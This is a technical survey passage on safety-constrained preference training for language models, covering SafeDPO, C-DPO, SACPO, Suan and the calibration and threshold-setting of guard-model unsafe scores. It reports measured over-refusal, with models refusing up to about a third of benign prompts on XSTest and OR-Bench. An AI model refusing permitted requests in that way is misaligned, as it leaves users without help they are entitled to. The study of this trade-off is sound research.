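Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the policy writes the responses during training. The average penalty then depends on $\theta$, because $\theta$ determines how often the policy gives each response. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) note in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that this objective can't be differentiated directly, which is why developers use reinforcement-learning algorithms. They then have to generate and score new responses throughout training, and much of DPO's appeal is that it avoids this work.

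A developer could keep the stored responses and multiply each penalty by $\rho(y)$, the factor by which training has changed that response's probability. If the reference model wrote the responses, this gives the correct average penalty for the model being trained, and a nonzero gradient. But $\rho(y)$ is a product over every token, so raising each of 300 token probabilities by 1% multiplies it by about 20, and a few responses would soon dominate the estimate. The methods below instead change how the loss treats a stored pair, or which of its responses counts as preferred.

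### Shifting the margin

Nguyen and colleagues derive a pairwise loss from the policy that is best under the penalised objective. They use a binary safety label, but the same steps work for a hinge. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda h)/\beta}$. Comparing its probabilities for two responses cancels the normalising constant and leaves

$$\beta M^* = (r_w - r_l) - \lambda(h_w - h_l)$$

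where $M = \log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)$ is the log-ratio margin and $M^*$ is its value under the best policy. Annotators who judge helpfulness choose according to $r_w - r_l$, which equals $\beta M^* + \lambda(h_w - h_l)$. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the policy under training in place of the best one, gives

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta M + \lambda(h_w - h_l)\big)$$

The plus sign is correct even though it lowers the loss when the preferred response is the more unsafe one. The annotators ignored safety, but the policy's margin reflects reward minus penalty, so the penalty has to be added back to predict their choices. The policy can then favour the safe response and still fit the choices of annotators who favoured the unsafe one.

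This loss does have a useful gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta M - \lambda(h_w-h_l)\big)\,\nabla_\theta M$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta M$, which favours the preferred response over the rejected one, is the same as in ordinary DPO. The hinge appears only in the preceding factor $\sigma(\cdot)$, which weights the pair. This weight is always positive, so every update favours the response that the annotator preferred. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for a family of losses, the safety term changes a pair's weight but not which response the update favours.

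Suppose the preferred response has an unsafe score of 0.8, the rejected one has 0.3, and $\lambda = 10$. Suppose also that the log-ratio margin is 0, as it is for every pair when training starts from the reference model. The next table shows the pair's weight at four thresholds, as the annotator labelled it and with the two responses swapped.

| Threshold | $\lambda(h_w-h_l)$ before swapping | Weight favouring the unsafe response | Weight favouring the safe response after a swap |
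|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau=0.2$ | 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| $\tau=0.5$ | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| $\tau=0.7$ | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| $\tau=0.85$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary DPO would give this pair a weight of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the hinge cuts the weight to about a tenth of that, but the update still favours the unsafe response. Swapping the pair produces a strong update towards the safer response. At a threshold of 0.85, neither response is penalised, so training reinforces the unsafe response at full strength. Swapping pairs by the same threshold wouldn't help, because both responses would count as safe.

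The threshold affects this pair only when it lies between the two scores. Any threshold below 0.3 gives a shift of 5, because $\tau$ cancels when both scores exceed it. In that case, a scorer that overestimates both scores by the same amount doesn't change the shift either.

### Why disagreement matters

Although every update favours the annotator's choice, this loss can still produce a safe policy because annotators disagree. Suppose the unsafe response in the example has a reward 1 higher than the safe one, so that 73% of annotators prefer it and 27% prefer the safe response. At $\tau = 0.5$, each label favouring the unsafe response has a weight of 0.05, and each label favouring the safe one has a weight of 0.95. The total push towards the safe response is therefore about seven times as strong. The two pushes balance when $\beta M = 1 - 3 = -2$, measured from the unsafe response to the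 safe one, which is exactly the penalised optimum.

The guarantee in Nguyen and colleagues is much weaker in practice than it looks, because the proof assumes data that cover every possible comparison. A real dataset often has only one label for each pair. If that label favours the unsafe response, nothing in the pair favours the safer one, and the policy has to learn the safer behaviour from similar pairs with the opposite label.

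The choice of loss also affects how much weight each pair gets. The logarithmic loss above belongs to a family of losses that compare the policy's probability ratios with those implied by the data. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a member of this family that gives more weight to pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. At their setting, the swapped example at $\tau = 0.5$ would get a weight of about 9.3 instead of 0.95. Without the swap, the weight favouring the unsafe response would be 0.46, hardly lower than in plain DPO, and a shift of 30 would raise it to about 100. Correcting the labels is therefore essential with this loss, and Nguyen and colleagues swap such pairs before training.

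### Relabelling with a combined reward

A swap is justified when the safe response is better overall, counting both reward and penalty. In the example at $\tau = 0.5$, the swap is justified unless the unsafe response's reward is more than 3 higher. Checking this requires a reward estimate for each response, which a preference label doesn't supply.

Liu and colleagues get these estimates from a reward model and a cost model. Their method, C-DPO, computes $r - \lambda c$ for both responses in a stored pair, where $c$ is the cost. It then draws a new preference label from the Bradley–Terry formula with this combined reward, and trains on the new labels with the ordinary DPO loss. The original labels are unsuitable because the people who gave them were not applying this trade-off.

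To include a hinge, the labels can be drawn using $r - \lambda h$ instead of $r$. The example's unsafe response then has a combined reward 2 lower than the safe one, so about 88% of new labels would favour the safe response. With enough data, relabelling leads to the same optimum as the shifted loss. The advantage is that most of the updates now point towards the safe response, even if the original dataset had one label per pair, but errors in the reward model now affect the labels.

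C-DPO also adjusts the weight $\lambda$. After a DPO run, it measures the new policy's average cost, raises $\lambda$ if the cost is over the limit and lowers it otherwise, then relabels the data and trains again. With a limit of zero, a weight of 1 gave an average reward of 2.90 and an average cost of −9.47, which is safer than the limit required, at least on average. Lowering the weight to 0.4 still met the limit and raised the reward to 4.26.

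Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the repeated training by calculating the weight in advance. For a limit $d$ on the average unsafe score, their method (CAN) amounts to finding the non-negative $\mu$ that minimises

$$D(\mu) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r(x,y)-\mu(u(x,y)-d))/\beta}\big]\Big]$$

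Everything in this formula comes from the reference model's own responses, so a developer can sample and score them once, then reuse them for different limits and values of $\beta$. The function is convex and has one variable per constraint, so minimising it takes little compute. In one illustration, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each. Their method then trains the policy once, on the reward adjusted by the weight this minimisation gives.

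For the three-response example in the previous section, this calculation gives the same multiplier, 3.42, without any training. It can also set the weight of a per-response hinge if $h$ replaces $u$. For example, limiting the average excess over the threshold to 0.016 gives a weight of about 10. The estimate is less reliable when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward is higher by 1 counts about 22,000 times as much, so the result may depend on a handful of samples.

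Huang and colleagues also replace the absolute limit with a relative one, requiring the policy's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a set margin. This requirement doesn't change if a constant is added to the scores of all responses to a prompt, so it works with scores learned only from comparisons. But if the reference model is dangerous, a policy can exceed its score by a large margin and still be dangerous.

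In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) retrained both versions of CAN at several preset weights. The version that uses reward and safety models gave harmless responses only 40–50% of the time at weights from 0.1 to 2. The version that replaces those models with preference-trained language models rose from 48% harmless responses at a weight of 0.15 to 91% at 3.2, but its helpfulness fell from 5.35 to 0.61. On this scale, the supervised reference model scores 0 and a model trained with DPO on helpfulness scores 10. Because the weights were preset, these runs are weak evidence of how well the advance calculation chooses one.

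### Training in stages

Wachi and colleagues split the work into two ordinary alignment runs, using the fact that an exponential of a sum is a product:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(r-\lambda h)/\beta} = \big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{r/\beta}\big)\; e^{-h/(\beta/\lambda)}$$

The bracket on the right is proportional to the best policy for reward alone. Their method, SACPO, first trains the policy on helpfulness. It then trains on safety with the result as the new reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ as the KL coefficient. In the three-response example, helpfulness training alone gives 61% harmful answers. Safety training with a hinge at $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$ then cuts this to 4%, the same result as training on both at once.

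In theory the order of the runs doesn't matter, but real training runs stop short of the optimum, so it may matter in practice. Splitting the runs lets the helpfulness and safety data come from different prompts and even take different forms. For example, the safety stage could use KTO, a loss for single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, which suits a dataset of safe/unsafe labels.

To get a hinge penalty from SACPO, a developer would have to drop the pairs in which both responses are well below the threshold, or label them at random. A hinge treats such responses as tied, but harmlessness comparisons still rank them, so training on these pairs rewards making a safe response even safer, as a linear penalty does. The KL coefficient in the safety stage is also only 0.01 with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 10$, which does little to keep the policy near its starting point.

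### SafeDPO

Dai and colleagues first required that no response have a cost above zero, then relaxed this to a condition on the average cost. Kim and colleagues keep the original condition and treat the reward of any unsafe response as minus infinity. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ on safe responses and gives unsafe ones zero probability.

Under this reward, a safe response always beats an unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is. This makes it possible to correct the labels without a reward model, using a binary safety label for each response:

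- If the preferred response is safe, SafeDPO keeps the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, it swaps them.
- If both are unsafe, it drops the pair.

The ordinary DPO loss on the edited pairs is then the correct loss for the hard constraint. Pairs in which both responses are unsafe can be dropped because the best policy never gives either response, so their order doesn't matter. SafeDPO has no explicit threshold, but if the labels come from a graded scorer, the developer sets one by choosing the score that separates safe from unsafe. Responses scored just above it count as fully unsafe.

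The theory makes two assumptions. For every prompt, the reference model must give safe responses with a total probability of at least some $\delta > 0$, which is reasonable because a refusal is nearly always possible. Rewards must also lie between fixed bounds $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Kim and colleagues then show how large a finite penalty $C$ on every unsafe response would need to be to keep their total probability below $\epsilon$:

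$$C \;\ge\; (r_{\max}-r_{\min}) + \beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

In the three-response example, rewards span a range of 3, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model is safe 70% of the time. By this formula, a penalty of 6.75 is enough to keep the harmful share below 1%, and the actual share at that penalty is about 0.2%. The bound doesn't apply to a graded hinge. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$, a response scored 0.51 gets a penalty of only 0.1, and the worst possible score gets only 5.

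SafeDPO also has an optional margin $\Delta$ for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. After swapping, the safe one is always preferred, and the loss for such a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(\beta M - \Delta)$$

This is the shifted loss from before, with binary scores and $\Delta = \lambda(1-\tau)$. A margin of 10 is equivalent to a weight of 20 at a threshold of 0.5. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the optimum. With corrected labels, the loss on these pairs keeps falling as $M$ grows, so the optimum has an infinite gap between safe and unsafe responses whatever the value of $\Delta$. Real training stops at a finite gap, where the margin matters because it keeps the pair's weight high for longer.

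### What the swap contributes

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They also added the margin to ordinary DPO with three other sets of labels, which separates the margin's effect from the swap's. The table gives the share of responses that a cost model rated harmless, and helpfulness on the same scale as before.

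| Training labels | Harmless, $\Delta=0$ | Harmless, $\Delta=10$ | Helpfulness, $\Delta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 38.6% | 51.6% | 9.18 |
| Helpfulness, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 50.5% | 62.1% | 8.82 |
| Harmlessness | 76.8% | 93.9% | 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | – | 97.2% | 4.86 |

The helpfulness row directly tests shifting the margin without correcting the labels. The margin helps, but nearly half the responses are still harmful, as one would expect if training keeps slightly favouring unsafe responses labelled as preferred.

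SafeDPO and the filtered helpfulness data both exclude pairs with two unsafe responses and include pairs whose preferred response is safe. They differ only in pairs whose preferred response is unsafe and whose rejected response is safe, which filtering discards and SafeDPO keeps with the preference swapped. At a margin of 10, these swapped pairs account for the whole increase from 62.1% to 97.2%.

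Kim and colleagues call the margin's effect on other labels modest, which understates the result for harmlessness labels. With these labels, which already rank the safe response first, the margin raised the harmless share by 17 points and also increased helpfulness. The margin seems to work well when the labels rank the safe response first. It mattered less for SafeDPO itself, whose harmless share was comparable to that of Safe RLHF even at $\Delta = 0$. A margin of 50 made responses less helpful.

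Human ratings support the main result. Five annotators rated two responses per model to each of 100 test questions, and judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe, against 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the supervised reference model. With so few questions, the difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is too small to be meaningful. Both scored about 50% on helpfulness, against 87% for the reference model. SafeDPO's practical advantage over Safe RLHF is that it doesn't need a reward model, a cost model or reinforcement learning.

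The drawback is that SafeDPO refuses more safe prompts than Safe RLHF or SACPO on XSTest. This benchmark has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, and 200 unsafe ones. SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the unsafe prompts but refused 12.4% of the safe ones, fully or partly. Safe RLHF gave harmless answers to 84.5% of the unsafe prompts and refused 3.2% of the safe ones, and the figures for SACPO were 86% and 2.4%. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the hard constraint, which is plausible because a rule that treats every unsafe label as infinitely bad gives a borderline response no credit for being useful.

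### Suan's objections

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, argue that the problem comes from all losses that depend only on the gap between two responses. The gap can widen even while both responses become less likely, as Lambert warned about DPO. The lost probability then goes to other text, which may be a pointless refusal or poor writing. When they fine-tuned a Gemma-2 model, the preferred responses became markedly less likely under both DPO and SafeDPO.

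A large safety margin probably makes this worse. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 10$, the settings in SafeDPO's main experiment, a pair's weight falls to one half only when $M$ reaches 100. By then, training has multiplied the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by $e^{100}$. Training has no natural stopping point at which the policy has learned the preference.

Cherednichenko and Klypa also argue that optimality proofs matter less than they seem to, because training rarely reaches the optimum. They therefore choose the gradients they want and work back to a loss:

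$$-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} + \kappa\Big) \;+\; \beta\!\!\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\!\!\log\cosh\Big(\tfrac12\log\rho(y)\Big)$$

The constant $\kappa$ is a margin on preferences. It is written as $\tau$ in the paper, but it is unrelated to any threshold on unsafe scores. Because it has the opposite sign to SafeDPO's margin, pairs that are already in the right order lose weight sooner. The other term, a regulariser, pulls each response separately back towards its reference probability, so it raises the probability of a preferred response that has become less likely. This pull is bounded, which prevents the regulariser from dominating training.

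The bound also makes the regulariser weak at the chosen setting of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$. It can balance the preference term only once the preferred response is at least seven times as likely as the rejected one. The preference term compares raw probabilities, which are lower for longer texts, so a pair whose preferred response is much longer will keep nearly full weight for a long time, whatever its content.

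They compared the methods on eight open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Averaging their results over the models gives the following.

| Method | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Benign prompts refused, OR-Bench | Benign prompts refused, XSTest | Answer quality, AlpacaEval (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.2% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 25.3% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 17.7% | 3.15 |
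| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 4.37 |

Suan nearly eliminates the extra refusals and keeps answer quality at the level of the supervised model. But it gives harmful answers more than twice as often as SafeDPO, so the claim that its safety alignment is superior holds only for the balance between safety and helpfulness. Ordinary DPO refused more benign prompts than SafeDPO, which supports the view that over-refusal is not specific to the hard constraint.

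The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings using AlpacaEval, XSTest and a set of malicious instructions, but ran the other methods at their published defaults. However, they did not use OR-Bench for tuning, and a gap of 4% against 21% is too large to dismiss.

Suan uses no unsafe score in its loss. Its safety training comes entirely from the choice of pairs, so it cannot penalise a severe violation more than a borderline one.

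### A different hinge

Some preference losses already contain a hinge, which is easy to confuse with a safety penalty. Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, test a loss they call Safe-SLiC, based on an earlier method named SLiC:

$$\max(0,\; 1 - \beta M)$$

This hinge applies to the preference margin and uses no safety scorer or threshold. It depends on $\theta$, so it has a gradient, and it stops pushing two responses apart once $\beta M$ reaches 1. "Safe" refers to the training data, in which the safer response is preferred. The same paper's "Safe-DPO" is ordinary DPO on such data, without SafeDPO's swapping, dropping or margin.

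Kim and colleagues point out that their recipe extends to other losses on the preference margin. Adding the safety shift to SLiC, which is itself a hinge loss, gives $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta M - \lambda(h_w - h_l))$. For the pair scored 0.8 and 0.3, with $\tau = 0.5$, $\lambda = 10$ and $M = 0$, the expression inside the maximum is −2, so the loss and its gradient are zero. The logarithmic loss would still push slightly towards the unsafe response. If the preferred and rejected responses were swapped, the SLiC loss would push towards the safe response at full strength until $\beta M$ reached 4.

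## How accurate unsafe scores are, and how a threshold is set

Every penalty described so far uses the unsafe score as if it were accurate. A threshold works as intended only if the scorer ranks worse responses higher and its scores match how often responses are harmful. Many scorers rank responses well but give scores that are too high or too low.

### Measuring ranking and calibration

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

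AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a developer uses only one, often a strict one. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate better reflects this use. For example, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of unsafe responses flagged when the threshold is high enough to flag only 1% of safe responses.

Calibration is agreement between score and frequency. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ responses into bins by score and averages the gap in each bin:

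$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{u}_b - f_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in bin $b$, $\bar{u}_b$ is their average score and $f_b$ is the fraction that are unsafe.

Suppose a scorer gives 0.7 to every unsafe response and 0.6 to every safe one, and half of all responses are unsafe. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.65 would separate the two groups exactly. But none of the responses scored 0.6 are unsafe and all of those scored 0.7 are, so the ECE is $0.5\times0.6 + 0.5\times0.3 = 0.45$. A hinge at $\tau=0.5$ would penalise every safe response half as heavily as an unsafe one. Conversely, a scorer that gives every response the overall unsafe rate has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

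Many studies of classifiers compute ECE by comparing accuracy with confidence, the probability that a classifier assigns to the label it predicts. This can hide errors that affect a hinge penalty. Suppose half the responses have an unsafe score of 0.9 and half have a score of 0.1, and that all of the first group and 20% of the second are unsafe. Confidence is 0.9 in both groups and accuracy across them is 90%, so ECE computed from confidence is zero, even though the unsafe scores in both groups are 0.1 too low.

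### Strong classifiers with poor probabilities

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guard models (safety classifiers that screen prompts and responses) on seven public benchmarks. They measured ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which resembles AUROC but also reflects how many of the flagged items are unsafe. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives each model's average ECE over the three benchmarks that include responses as well as prompts.

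| Guard model | AUPRC | ECE, all benchmarks | ECE, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.089 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.069 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.906 | 0.118 | 0.065 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.122 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.773 | 0.198 | 0.286 |

Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking texts by how unsafe they were, but it was less well calibrated overall than Llama Guard 3, which was much worse at ranking. The best-calibrated model overall was LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model. It hides parts of a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first under the assumption that the text is unsafe and then under the assumption that it is safe. The unsafe score is $\sigma$ applied to the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

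A safety penalty needs scores only for responses. WildGuard and Granite Guardian scored responses about as well as LLaDA-Guard, whose lead comes from the benchmarks of prompts.

ShieldGemma 2B is the clearest example of how poor calibration can make a threshold miss unsafe responses. On responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, its AUPRC was a respectable 0.91, but at a threshold of 0.5 its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.26. If nearly all its flags were correct, it flagged only about 15% of the unsafe responses. A hinge at 0.5 would leave the rest unpenalised, although a lower threshold would catch many more of them.

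The prompt also affects how some guard models classify a response. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for NemoGuard, which has a separate template for judging responses. This kind of error would be harmful in training because it would penalise a model even when it answered dangerous prompts safely.

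Calibration figures also depend on how researchers read the classifier's output. For Qwen3Guard 0.6B on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 0.288, while *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.045. The figures probably differ because Lek and colleagues used the strict score, which counts "controversial" as unsafe.

### Scores that pile up at 0 and 1

Some recent guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model of this kind with ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter classifier that outputs a probability directly. The two detected harmful responses about equally well, with average F1 scores of 76.6 and 77.3. But 99.8% of the reasoning model's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, presumably because the written reasoning usually determines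 the verdict before the model gives it.

Such scores leave almost no room to adjust a threshold. If 5% of safe responses score 1, any threshold below 1 flags all of them, and no threshold can reduce the false-positive rate to 1% while catching unsafe responses that also score 1. Na found that the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. A hinge would also penalise every flagged response equally, as it does with binary labels.

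Averaging the verdicts from several runs of reasoning probably wouldn't do much to restore intermediate scores, because only 2.5% of verdicts on text changed when Na resampled the reasoning. Na tested only one reasoning model, so others may behave differently.

Temperature scaling reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. It divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number, the temperature, which changes the scores but not their ranking. At a temperature of 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, so a threshold of 0.8 no longer flags the response. A developer who recalibrates a scorer therefore has to convert the threshold too.

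### Estimating risk by sampling

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, built a scorer whose training targets are probabilities. They stopped a language model after the first few tokens of its response, sampled 16 continuations, and had a judging model label each one safe or unsafe. The share labelled unsafe is the risk at that point, and ProbGuard learns to predict it from the probabilities the language model gave to possible tokens for those first few tokens of the response.

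ProbGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on ten-token openings was 72% lower than that of the best rival across nine combinations of model and dataset. The comparison favours ProbGuard, because most of the rivals were built to classify existing text rather than to forecast how a ten-token opening will continue. The same judging model also supplied the training targets and the test answers.

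The share of responses flagged as unsafe depends heavily on the judge. On a PKU-SafeRLHF test set in which half the responses were unsafe, the judge in ProbGuard flagged 5.8% of the responses that the dataset labels as safe, while GPT-5 flagged 41.4% of them and Gemini 3 Pro 39.2%. The unsafe share of the test set would therefore be about 70% under GPT-5's labels, compared with 50% under the dataset's. A scorer can be calibrated only to a particular standard of harm, so the meaning of a threshold of 0.3 depends on that standard.

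Sampling also adds noise. If the true risk is 0.3, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of about 0.11. Huang, Yao and colleagues found that 3.6% of safe/unsafe decisions changed when they used 16 continuations instead of 128. The estimate applies only to the model as it was when sampled, since further training changes how it would continue the same opening.

### A threshold from the costs of errors

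With a calibrated score, a developer can derive the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of flagging a safe response and $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing an unsafe one. Flagging a response with score $u$ has an expected cost of $(1-u)\,c_{FP}$, and letting it pass has an expected cost of $u\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$u > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

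If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. Equal costs give 0.5.

This rule depends entirely on the scorer's calibration. For the scorer that gave 0.6 to every safe response, a threshold of 0.1 would flag everything. The rule also sorts responses into safe and unsafe, which suits a method such as SafeDPO that uses those labels. But a hinge gives almost no penalty to a response just above the threshold, so setting $\tau=0.1$ barely discourages a response scored 0.12.

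If the aim is only to minimise expected harm, a calibrated score needs no threshold. A response with a 4% risk does twice the expected harm of one with a 2% risk, so the penalty should be proportional to $u$ down to zero. A threshold makes sense if the developer is willing to accept small risks, or if differences between low scores are mostly noise.

When the consequences of errors are hard to quantify, a developer can instead choose a cut-off that reproduces expert labels. In *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026) used 200 responses labelled by clinicians to choose a cut-off of 0.85 on a score where higher means safer. They used the cut-off to evaluate models, not in the training loss. To test how much it depended on the sample, they resampled the 200 labels with replacement 10,000 times. The best cut-off stayed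 between 0.83 and 0.87 in 95% of the resamples, and moving it within that range changed the measured safety rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. The narrow interval suggests that sampling error is small, but the cut-off may not suit responses unlike those 200.

### A quantile of safe scores

Another method needs only safe examples. The developer scores a sample of responses known to be safe and sets $\tau$ so that a chosen share of them, say 5%, score above it. The scores don't have to be calibrated, or even be probabilities.

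Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) define their detector's threshold this way in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. The detector learns what a language model's internal activations look like on safe text, and gives high scores to anything unusual. They avoid unsafe examples because new attacks and kinds of harm keep appearing, so a labelled collection soon becomes incomplete.

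The sample's false-positive rate is only an estimate of the true one. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error for every possible threshold at once. With 95% confidence, the share of $n$ sampled scores above any threshold differs from the true share by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 safe examples this margin is 0.043, so when the nominal false-positive rate is 5%, the true rate is guaranteed only to be below about 9.3%. The margin shrinks slowly, and with 10,000 examples the bound is still 6.4%. At a nominal rate of 1%, the bound with 1,000 examples is 5.3%.

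This bound applies when a developer looks at the scores and tries many thresholds before choosing one. A developer who decides in advance to use the fiftieth-highest of 1,000 scores can use a tighter, exact bound of about 6.2%. Both bounds require the safe examples to be drawn independently from the same source as the safe responses the threshold will later apply to.

Neither bound limits how many unsafe responses are missed, because the threshold is set without using unsafe responses. In Chen and colleagues' results on activations from Llama 3 8B, one of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.937 but caught only 46% of unsafe examples at a 5% false-positive rate. On activations from Ministral 8B, a method with an AUROC of 0.892 caught 46%, while another with an AUROC of 0.829 caught 69%. A developer choosing a scorer for a strict threshold should compare recall at that threshold, since the scorer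 with the higher AUROC may catch fewer unsafe responses.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods use a labelled calibration sample to give a guarantee that holds for any distribution of scores. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses one to decide when a simple model can safely replace an expensive one on tabular data. The same procedure could set a threshold $\tau$ for unsafe scores, below which responses go unpenalised. It would choose the highest $\tau$ for which the unsafe share of these unpenalised responses is provably at most some limit $\alpha$.

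The proof uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper confidence limit on a proportion. If 300 calibration responses score below $\tau$ and none is unsafe, the true unsafe share below $\tau$ is at most about 0.76%, with 90% confidence. Setting $\tau$ at a quantile of the safe scores gives no such bound on missed harm.

But when unsafe responses are rare, a threshold can meet this guarantee without catching any of them. If 1% of all responses are unsafe, a threshold that penalises nothing still satisfies a 2% limit on the unsafe share of unpenalised responses. Limiting the share of unsafe responses that go unpenalised would prevent this, but estimating that share requires enough unsafe examples.

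The way Uddin and colleagues search for the threshold is also flawed. They try the most permissive setting first and move to stricter ones until the bound is met, and argue that this needs no correction for multiple tests. But the principle they cite requires the search to stop at the first failure, and theirs continues until a setting passes. Two independent tests with a 10% error rate each would have a 19% chance of at least one false pass. Tests at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so the increase over 10% is smaller, but the stated guarantee doesn't follow. A valid search would start from a strict setting fixed in advance, loosen it step by step and keep the last setting that passes before the first failure.

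Conformal guarantees don't require calibrated scores. When Uddin and colleagues recalibrated their scores, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.18 to 0.06, but the share of cases they could safely hand to the simple model changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. How well the scores ranked cases mattered more than calibration. With a hinge, calibration would still affect the size of the penalty above the threshold.

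### Testing the finished model

A developer can also apply the guarantee to the trained model instead of the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends Safe RLHF in this way. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains separate reward and cost models, tests safety on held-out data, and deploys only a model that meets the constraint with high probability.

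The simplest test of this kind checks whether an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. The model that Liu and colleagues trained with C-DPO had an average cost of −0.58 against a limit of zero, with a standard deviation of 16.70. If that average came from 1,000 test responses, the 95% upper bound would be $-0.58 + 1.645\times16.70/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.29$, and the model would fail. With the same average and standard deviation, it would need about 2,250 responses to pass.

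This test has the advantage of using responses from the model that will be deployed. It needs fresh prompts each time, because its guarantee no longer holds if a developer retrains and retests on the same prompts until a model passes. Like the guarantees for the penalty, this one limits estimated rather than actual harm.

### When the responses change

Setting a threshold on a calibration sample relies on later responses being similar to that sample. Preference training is meant to change the model's responses, so a threshold that works on the starting model may fail on the trained one.

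One cause is that unsafe responses become rarer, as in the Safe RLHF figures given earlier. If the unsafe share falls from 53% to 2.45% and the distribution of scores within the safe and unsafe groups stays the same, then by Bayes' rule the odds that a response with any given score is unsafe fall by a factor of about 45. For a scorer calibrated at the start, a score of 0.9 then means a 17% chance that the response is unsafe. A threshold of 0.5, set by treating both kinds of error as equally bad, would have to rise to 0.978 to still correspond to a 50% chance.

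Assuming that scores stay the same within each group is optimistic, because a penalty removes the unsafe responses that the scorer catches and leaves those it misses. The next table applies the earlier exact solution with $\tau=0.5$, $\lambda=10$, $\beta=1$ and equal rewards for all responses.

| Type of response | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.1 | 50% | 89.6% |
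| Unsafe, caught | 0.9 | 45% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe, missed | 0.3 | 5% | 9.0% |

Training cuts the total unsafe share from 50% to 10.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that the threshold catches falls from 90% to 14%. The false-positive rate stays at zero, so a check on safe responses would not reveal this drop. The drop occurs even if training never steers the policy towards the scorer's errors, and such steering would make it larger.

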